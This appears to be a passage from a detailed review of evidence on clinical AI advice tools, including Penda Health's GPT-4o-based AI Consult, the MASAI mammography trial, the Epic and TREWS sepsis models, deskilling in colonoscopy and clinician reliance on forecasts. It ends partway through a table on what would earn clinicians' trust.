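Written cases leave out most of a clinic's work, including examining the patient and finding time to read the advice. Two large studies with real patients have examined AI Consult, the LLM tool in Penda Health's Nairobi clinics.

Penda's record system sends each patient's notes to GPT-4o with Penda's own instructions, which summarise local guidelines and give sample responses, so clinicians don't have to write prompts. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds. Only a red alert interrupts the clinician, who can acknowledge it and continue without changing anything. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. If a clinician changes an entry, the model checks it again. Penda calls a visit "left in red" if the model's last response on any part of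 the visit was red.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen, which shows how often clinicians correct a problem without a prompt.

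At first the visible alerts made little difference, and both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda's managers then began a campaign in which respected colleagues coached the others, and each clinician with the tool received their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

A panel of 108 doctors reviewed notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The results below cover the period after the first month.

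| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits for each one avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. That is a useful improvement, but reviewers still found a significant treatment error in about half the visits with the tool. When two doctors reviewed the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to have created the benefit.

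A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer may record an error. A reminder to write it down removes that error without changing the patient's care. More complete notes could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but they are a weaker explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions, which the reviewers also found. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

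About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients later went elsewhere for treatment is also a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). A patient who wants antibiotics for a cold and gets them may be satisfied, so a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could lead more patients to seek treatment elsewhere.

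### The randomised trial

The June 2026 trial by Agweyu and colleagues had a stronger measure of patients' health and followed up almost all patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and 52 of the officers were randomly assigned the tool. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing each patient's group. A case counted as treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases qualified.

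Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), a crude odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which suggests that the tool reduced failures, but the interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no effect.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the adjusted one takes account of where patients were treated and by whom. Random assignment of officers did not spread the two groups evenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

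| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in total, because most of its patients come from clinic A. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their own results, but their estimates fit this account, favouring the tool in 14 of 16 clinics. Those 14 estimates aren't independent evidence, though, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjustment also allows for differences between officers, so a few officers with unusually many failures would affect the adjusted figure less than the crude one.

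The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, which adds a little uncertainty because the two groups differed by only eight failures.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Under the same planning assumptions, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a reduction as small as the one they estimated. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that a large effect was unlikely because many primary care patients have conditions that get better anyway.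 Even a meaningful improvement in a clinician's reasoning may therefore barely change what happens to them.

The tool did improve the clinicians' notes. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used it. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may have contained the model's reasoning that the officer hadn't thought through.

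Measures of the officers' care changed much less. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The correctness of antibiotic use was similar, as were the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, and the tool may have helped with problems that the researchers didn't examine separately. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but that cost excludes installation and support.

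The tool added very little time to visits in the trial, where the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the 2025 study, the median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Penda was pressing clinicians to resolve alerts during that study, whereas the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. The tool may therefore have added less time in the trial partly because officers acknowledged some alerts without acting on them.

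### A thousand red alerts

The family physicians in the trial reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had accompanied red alerts. They assessed how safe and appropriate each one was and whether the officer had followed it. The table combines "definitely" and "mostly" safe into one category and the two unfavourable ratings into another.

| Advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
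|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

About 92% of the advice was safe, yet officers fully followed only 19.5% of it. The physicians also judged whether each officer's decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified, and concluded that 716 of the 1,000 decisions were not. That total alone doesn't show under-reliance, because an officer can also be wrong to follow advice. The trial's flow diagram breaks the decisions down further:

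| Officer's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully followed the advice | 180 | 15 |
| Partly followed it | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

So 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions were failures to follow the advice fully. Officers departed from neutral or unsafe advice only 67 times in total, which means at least 634 of these failures were departures from advice that the physicians considered safe. In the physicians' judgement, under-reliance was by far the more common error.

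The officers showed some ability to recognise bad advice, since they ignored 40% of the unsafe advice but only 22% of the safe advice. However, they fully followed about a fifth of each. Safe advice outnumbered unsafe advice by nearly 22 to 1, so they would have had to be far more selective for their refusals to do more good than harm. The figures for unsafe advice are rough because they come from only 42 cases.

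Calling this under-reliance assumes that the physicians, who worked from records, were right about what each officer should have done. An officer may have known but not recorded that a patient couldn't pay for a test or had refused an injection. One of Penda's clinicians complained in the 2025 study that the tool advised against injectable drugs even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. An alert may also contain several suggestions, and officers who acted on only the important ones would count as having followed it partly. The 214 cases in which officers unjustifiably ignored the advice altogether are clearer evidence of a problem than the 487 in which they followed part of it.

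Low uptake may help explain the weak effect on patients. If the advice halved treatment failures when officers followed it fully and had no effect otherwise, following it fully for a fifth of the patients who needed it would reduce failures in that group by only 10%. The trial tested the effect of offering advice that officers were free to ignore, which is the effect a clinic would get if it installed the tool the same way.

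Penda's earlier campaign shows that a clinic can raise uptake, but lowering the left-in-red rate is a poor target for appropriate reliance, because the rate also falls when clinicians follow mistaken red alerts they should have rejected. When 92% of the advice is safe, pushing clinicians to comply may do good overall, but it also teaches them that overruling the model will be held against them, even in the few cases where a patient needs them to overrule it.

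The review of red alerts can't show problems that the model missed, but the 2025 study gives an idea of how common they might be. Where the model's last response on treatment was green, the reviewing doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% where it was red. A clinician who took green to mean that the treatment was sound would therefore often have been wrong by the reviewers' standard. For tests, error rates were about 30% whatever the colour.

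### When software also decides who reads the scan

AI Consult commented on decisions without changing who made them, but in breast screening, software can also change how many people look at a scan. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with a system in which software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists then read the highest-scoring mammograms, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores and the suspicious areas the software had marked. They did 44% fewer readings under this system. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the two-year follow-up results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

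| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are the best available sign of what screening missed. The lower number with AI could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. This is reassuring about omission errors. A single radiologist might easily become less careful with a mammogram that the software has scored as low-risk, but if many cancers had been missed this way, the number of interval cancers should have risen.

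Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This probably overstates the improvement. The two randomly assigned groups were similar in size and should have had about the same number of cancers, but the totals were 355 without AI and 420 with it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Early detection can save a woman's life if the cancer is dangerous, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if the cancer would never have troubled her. Longer follow-up will help show how many of the additional cancers were of each kind.

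The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't isolate the effect of the advice. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would have overlooked, or a high score may have made them more willing to call a woman back. They may also have read each mammogram more carefully because they had fewer to read. A hospital that copied the whole arrangement could reasonably expect similar results, but one that bought the software and kept two readers for every mammogram would be using an arrangement the trial didn't test.

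### Rare harms and errors that cancel out

Agweyu and colleagues found no serious adverse event that the tool had caused, but their trial was too small to rule out rare ones. When a harm occurs in none of *n* patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For the 4,693 patients in the tool group, that is about 1 in 1,560. Penda's clinics have about 400,000 visits a year, so a tool that seriously harmed 250 patients a year could have harmed no one in this trial. The investigators would also have missed any harm that nobody traced to the tool. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

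Two weeks of follow-up would also miss the consequences of a wrongly treated chronic disease. Officers used the tool for only about three months, too short a time to show whether they were losing skills. Clinicians with the tool in the 2025 study showed some early signs of learning. The share of their visits in which the model's first response on at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the other clinicians. Those with the tool may have become better at medicine, or better at writing notes that the model accepts.

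The difference between two totals also doesn't show how many failures a tool prevented and how many it caused. Suppose 100 patients would suffer treatment failure without a tool and 95 do with it. The tool may have prevented 5 failures and caused none, or prevented 30 and caused 25. A trial would report the same result in both cases, but a tool that caused 25 failures has a serious fault that its developers could look for and perhaps correct. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record what the clinician planned before the advice appeared, then have independent experts judge the plan, the advice and the final decision. Penda's record system already stores most of this information, because it sends the clinician's entries to the model before any advice comes back. The experts would need to review a random sample of visits, including those with a green tick.

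## Observation of systems in routine use

Hospital records can cover hundreds of thousands of patients over several years, so they may reveal rare harms and slow changes in clinicians' skill that trials miss. The patients are real, the clinicians are as busy as usual, and the software makes mistakes at its normal rate.

Records are much weaker evidence of cause, because nobody assigned the advice at random. Software sends alerts about sicker patients, so patients with alerts will tend to die more often than those without, however good the alerts are. Comparing a hospital before and after it installs a system avoids that problem, but staffing, guidelines and the mix of patients may change over the same months.

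Clinicians' responses to the advice can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction and clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a borderline patient, that patient may count as a case the software predicted. If the software gives no alert and nobody treats the patient, the case doesn't count as a miss. Both effects make the software look more accurate than it is.

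### The original Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

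| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. A flag raised the probability of sepsis from 7% to 12% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.9), so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

The website Patient Safety Solutions quotes a higher figure from the same study. Even with only one alert per patient, clinicians would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one who eventually developed sepsis. The counts above don't account for the difference. If clinicians re-evaluated patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

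Clinicians would also have learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics. Those 183 patients accounted for one in every 38 flagged stays, with or without sepsis.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

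The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting what the doctor already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an analysis in which the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe presents the 87% as the share of high-risk patients identified. It is more likely the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing.

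### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. The 2021 results are therefore out of date only for hospitals using the new version.

In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested both versions of the sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the original between 0.65 and 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version flagged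 about four to eight patients per true case, compared with seven to fourteen for the original.

The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

These figures count each patient once, but clinicians may receive several alerts about the same patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the difference in 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, where the new version was running silently and without local tuning. When they counted by patient, there were 6 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC was 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight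 hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell to 0.62.

The usual way of counting by patient overstates the model's accuracy. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms. A clinician reading an alert doesn't know whether or when sepsis will begin, so can't ignore those alarms.

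Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. In the four-system study, an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the total, and the researchers recommend such strategies. But in Boston, the same silence lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. If a false alarm at noon silences the system until 8 p.m. and the patient deteriorates at 5 p.m., the clinician gets no alert when one would be most useful. The problem may be smaller in hospitals that have tuned the model and so have fewer early false alarms.

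### TREWS and the speed of the response

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and introduced it in five hospitals. When it flags a patient, the clinician can open a page showing the reasons and record whether the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians at one of the hospitals, notes that the version there sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This gave clinicians less advance warning, presumably in exchange for fewer false alarms.

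| | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Flagged per true case | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Epic model, Michigan | 33% | 8 | 2 |
| New Epic version, four health systems | 60% (set by the researchers) | 4 to 8 | 3.5 to 15 |
| New Epic version, Boston area | 62% | 7 | 5 |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 82% | 4 | 16 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The researchers used different definitions of sepsis, and the original Michigan study covered only admitted patients, whereas the others included emergency visits, in many of which sepsis was probably easy to rule out.

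The best-known evidence that TREWS helps patients compares patients whose clinicians responded to the alert at different speeds. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner, after statistical adjustment, than those whose alert was dismissed or left unassessed. Mirugwe also cites lower mortality and shorter organ failure, and calls the study behind those results a trial, although it did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response.

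Confirming an alert means recording that the patient has sepsis. A doctor who believes this will order antibiotics, and might have believed it without the software. In that case, the doctor's own judgement leads to both the confirmation and the early treatment, but the early treatment is wrongly attributed to the alert.

The patients also differed, because clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for sepsis patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways, and alerts that arrived in the evening or at night. Such patients may well have worse outcomes regardless of the software.

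Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the alert has no effect on any of them. Half are straightforward cases with a 5% risk of death, and half are complicated cases with a 15% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 400 of the straightforward cases and 200 of the complicated ones. Of those 600 patients, 50 die, or 8.3%. Of the other 400, 50 also die, or 12.5%. Mortality is a third lower among the patients whose cases were confirmed quickly, even though the alert had no effect.

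The Johns Hopkins team adjusted for differences that appear in the record, but researchers can't adjust for a doctor's impression that a patient looks grey and clammy unless someone wrote it down. A stronger study would introduce the system at different hospitals in a random order and compare all their sepsis patients, including those whose alerts went unanswered.

The developers had a financial interest in the results. Saria, whose laboratory began work on TREWS, later founded Bayesian Health, a company that developed the system further, according to Scientific American.

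### How false alarms affect true ones

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss or ignore alerts after receiving too many that are false or unhelpful. If checking a patient takes five minutes, finding one true case takes 40 minutes when one flagged patient in eight has sepsis, about two hours when one in 25 does, and nine hours, more than most wards could spare, when one in 109 does. Prompted by complaints about excessive alerts, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted how many the original Epic model produced before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

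Ignoring a false alarm isn't under-reliance. A clinician who dismissed every flag in the 2021 Michigan study would have been right 88% of the time, but would also have dismissed all 843 correctly flagged cases. Clinicians can't tell which alerts are true until they check, so a habit of skipping the check leads them to dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

The TREWS records contain some direct evidence of under-reliance. Clinicians assessed 2,463 alerts within three hours for patients who had sepsis and later received a substantial course of antibiotics. They dismissed 712 of those alerts, or 29%. They more often dismissed alerts for patients without the typical symptoms. Experienced doctors need less help with obvious cases, so some of the advice they rejected was probably among the most valuable.

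Clinicians were also less likely to assess an alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. General busyness seems a less likely explanation, because a high number of admissions had no significant effect.

The contrast between the two systems also suggests that false alarms lead clinicians to ignore alerts. Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, whereas clinicians eventually assessed 89% of the TREWS alerts. But false alarms may explain only part of the difference. The Johns Hopkins team met clinicians at each hospital, recruited local supporters and ran a pilot before switching the alerts on everywhere, and Mirugwe thinks the clinicians' part in designing the system was important. People also ignore good advice for reasons other than false alarms. The clinical officers in Kenya often ignored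 red alerts, although reviewers judged 92% of the advice safe.

Over-reliance is harder to find in the same records. Clinicians confirmed 10,644 TREWS alerts, but only 5,388 were for patients who met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. The other 5,256 may include patients whom doctors treated because of a false alarm, patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and patients whose early treatment stopped an infection from getting worse. Researchers can't tell these groups apart because nobody recorded what the doctor thought before the alert.

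### Skill without the software

Records can also show how clinicians' own abilities change after they have worked with a system. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A standard measure of doctors' performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the video. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without the AI, from before and after its introduction. Sánchez reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If that decline is real, doctors working without the software missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

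Chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If about half of the procedures were in each period, the 95% confidence interval for a six-point fall is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points. This calculation assumes that the procedures are independent, though, and with only 19 doctors, a bad spell for a few of them could affect the result considerably.

Workload is a plausible alternative explanation, because a doctor with more patients may withdraw the instrument faster and inspect less of the bowel. The mix of patients may also have changed, since adenomas are more common in older people. If doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 18% of younger ones, the share of older patients would have to drop from 61% to 26% for age alone to produce the fall. That shift would be easy to see in the records, but smaller changes in age, symptoms and workload could together explain part of the decline.

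Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen, and so searched less actively when there was none. Switching the AI off for several months could help show which happened, because a lapse of attention should disappear quickly, while a lost skill would take practice to regain. The difference matters to a clinic planning for days when the software fails, since a reminder might correct inattention but not restore a lost skill.

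The overall effect on patients depends on how often doctors use the AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection rises by 9 points with the AI and falls by 6 when doctors work without it, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses the AI in more than 40% of procedures. If the AI adds only 2 points, the clinic has to use it in more than 75%.

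The smaller gain may be closer to what happens in practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* examined 17,604 routine colonoscopies and found detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. The extra adenomas were mainly tiny, and detection of advanced adenomas did not increase. If deskilling had made doctors there worse at unaided colonoscopy, part of the two-point difference would reflect their lost skill rather than a benefit from AI.

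A 2026 trial from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, reports that evidence is scarce on whether the software improves or weakens endoscopists' skills over time. It uses a different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Leaving out the tiniest polyps makes this a better test of whether doctors' ability to find larger ones is changing. The trial also includes endoscopists with different levels of experience, which matters because a trainee who always has the AI may never acquire the skill that a specialist could lose. For now, Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

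### Why incident reports are scarce

A hospital might hope to learn about misused advice from incident reports. Regulators collect information about faulty devices. Mirugwe cites a study of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (about 6%), mostly because of diagnostic errors, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

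A recall shows that a device was faulty, but not whether a clinician believed its output. If software misreads 200 scans, the fault may justify a recall whether radiologists correct every error or none, and the recall notice could look the same in both cases. A device may also mislead a clinician without any defect, because even software that performs as advertised is wrong about some patients.

Somebody can report that a clinician followed wrong advice only if they notice that the advice was wrong, know that the clinician saw it, and have reason to think it changed the decision. Suppose a patient's sepsis score stays low overnight, the doctor doesn't visit, and the patient is in shock by morning. The hospital may well file this omission error as delayed recognition of sepsis. An investigator would find no alert, dozens of later scores would have replaced the low one, and the doctor might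 not remember whether it influenced the decision not to visit.

The reverse error, dismissing a correct alert, is also easy to miss. If the patient deteriorates a day later, another team may be in charge, and the doctor who dismissed the alert may never hear about it. That doctor then has no reason to file a report or take the next alert more seriously.

Researchers have found more when they looked at records systematically. The physicians who discovered harmful LLM suggestions in final notes did so by reading 1,469 records rather than waiting for complaints. But few studies examine safety this way. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers often discussed patient safety but rarely measured it. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on clinicians' self-reports rather than on what they did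 with the advice.

### A log of reliance

To measure reliance, a hospital would need four linked entries for each decision.

| Entry | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement | The clinician's estimate and plan before the advice appears | A clinician who agreed all along looks like one who changed course |
| Advice shown | The exact output, the threshold, the software version, and when the clinician opened it | Later scores replace the one the clinician saw |
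| Final decision | What the clinician ordered or withheld, and the reason for overruling any advice | A sensible exception looks like neglect |
| Later outcome | The diagnosis, judged by reviewers who haven't seen the advice | The hospital can't tell which advice was right |

Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 sepsis alerts, 200 of them correct. Before the alert, clinicians already planned to treat 120 of the patients with sepsis and 150 of those without it, and they treated all of these patients. After the alert, they also treated 30 of the other 80 patients with sepsis and 65 of the other 650 without it.

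According to the log, the alerts could have changed the decision for only 30 of the 150 patients with sepsis whom clinicians treated. An ordinary audit would find only that clinicians treated 150 of the 200 patients with sepsis, and the hospital might credit the alerts with all 150. When the advice contradicted their plan, clinicians rejected it in 50 of the 80 cases where it was correct (63%) and accepted it in 65 of the 650 where it was wrong (10%). The 30 extra treatments were worth the 65 needless ones only if treating a missed case of sepsis does more good than about two unnecessary courses of antibiotics do harm.

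The alert may not have caused even those 95 changes, because a new laboratory result could have arrived in the same hour. Before switching the alerts on, the hospital could run the software silently for a few months while clinicians recorded their judgements, to see how often they changed them without advice. Afterwards it could compare similar wards that start using the alerts at different times.

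Hospital records already contain some evidence of when clinicians suspected sepsis. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test as a sign of that suspicion. When they evaluated the new Epic version using only its scores from before that order, its AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Orders are an imperfect substitute for a recorded judgement. A nurse may send a lactate test as part of a routine, while a doctor worried about sepsis may wait an hour before ordering anything. If an order comes after an alert, researchers can't tell from it what the doctor would have done without the alert.

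Clinicians can't write down a new judgement every 15 minutes, so the hospital would have to ask for one only at set moments, such as admission, and only for a random sample of patients. The screen should hide the current score until the clinician answers, unless the score is high enough to need urgent attention. If managers used the entries to discipline staff, clinicians would soon write whatever looked safest.

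The sample must include patients who never set off an alert, or the log will contain no omission errors. In the Boston study, about 1.5% of unflagged stays involved sepsis, so a random sample of 400 of these would include about six missed cases. That is enough to show that the software misses some cases, but the hospital would need to sample several thousand stays to study how clinicians respond when it does.

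## Interviews, surveys and design studies: what clinicians want from the advice

Hospital records can show that a clinician dismissed an alert but rarely show why, so researchers interview clinicians or try out designs with them. Several of these studies concern the high-risk decision of whether to implant a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a mechanical pump for a failing heart.

### A pump for a failing heart

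The pump takes over much of the work of the left ventricle, the chamber that sends blood around the body. Surgeons implant it in people with advanced heart failure, many of whom cannot get a transplant. A cable through the skin connects it to batteries outside the body.

*Identifying and overcoming barriers to referral in advanced heart failure*, a European scientific statement, reports that patients need anti-clotting drugs for life, with risks of bleeding and stroke, and can get infections where the cable enters the body. They must look after the device every day and respond to its alarms, and they often come to depend on a caregiver. In return, they may live much longer. In Cleveland Clinic's *Refining Patient Selection for LVAD Therapy*, a cardiologist who helped lead the main trial of a recent pump, the HeartMate 3, says that two-year survival is now comparable to that after a heart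 transplant.

Cardiologists and surgeons usually decide whether to offer the pump, and the patient can accept or refuse it. Nurse practitioners, coordinators who teach patients about the pump, social workers and palliative care staff also attend the team's meetings.

### A forecast in the corner of a slide

Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, wanted to know why clinicians so rarely used decision support that had worked well in laboratories. They thought designers had assumed too readily that clinicians would notice they needed help, go to a separate program, type in the patient's data and trust the result. Earlier fieldwork at three heart-pump centres had found that doctors considered most of these decisions routine and made many of them on ward rounds or in hallways. Senior doctors made the decisions but were rarely at the computers, which other staff used.

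One hospital had tried harder than most to use a published risk model. A nurse practitioner typed in every patient's data, and the team looked at the result in its meeting. The team stopped using the model after a year, when two journal articles reported that it was badly calibrated. That was a sound reason, but until then the team had been looking at forecasts without knowing about the fault.

Yang and colleagues designed a program that takes a patient's data from the electronic record and makes the slide for the team meeting. A small chart in the top right corner shows the patient's predicted survival and the most likely causes of death. The designers wanted the team to stop and discuss the chart only when it differed from their own view. They also hoped that a junior clinician could point to the chart instead of openly contradicting a senior doctor.

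Researchers interviewed 17 heart-pump clinicians at three US hospitals, and at two of these a doctor presented an invented case, with the chart, in the team's meeting. No hospital would let the researchers show forecasts for current patients. None of the clinicians objected to having a forecast in the meeting, and the nurses and coordinators were enthusiastic about slides that were generated automatically.

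Some of them also saw the slides as a way to be heard. They cared for patients who had done badly after the operation and often doubted that a small chance of longer life was worth it, but they felt that senior doctors took little notice. A survival chart might not help them much, because they were usually concerned about quality of life. The slide would have to include a forecast of that too to support their argument.

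The field test couldn't show whether the chart would make a team reconsider, because clinicians were unwilling to decide about a patient they had never met, and each presentation ended in a long silence. But their comments give some reasons to doubt that clinicians would scrutinize an unobtrusive forecast closely.

Clinicians read the same forecast of survival after the operation in opposite ways. Some thought it showed that a pump would be futile, and others that the team should implant one immediately, before the patient got worse. The forecast is compatible with both conclusions until someone compares it with survival without the operation. A team could therefore find support in the chart for whatever it already planned.

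The design also relies on disagreement to start a discussion, so it can't catch a mistake that the team and the software both make. The designers expected visible agreement to build trust in the system, but agreement about easy patients is poor evidence that the forecasts are right for difficult ones.

Even a clear disagreement might go unnoticed. At one hospital the team met around a 40-seat table, and only the people near the head joined the discussion. Most of the others sat too far from the screen to read it, so a junior doctor at the far end couldn't have pointed to a chart in the corner.

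Asking each member for an estimate before the chart appears would make disagreements easier to see, but the designers had set out to avoid adding a step to every case, including routine ones.

### What people say would earn their trust

*Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) examined what would persuade clinicians to believe a forecast. The study analysed 38 interviews from 2021 with 14 physicians, 6 nurse coordinators and 18 patients about a planned machine-learning calculator that would estimate survival with a heart pump.

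| Ground for trust | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Statistical measures, with minimums from about 70% to 90% | Whether the estimates turn out right or wrong |
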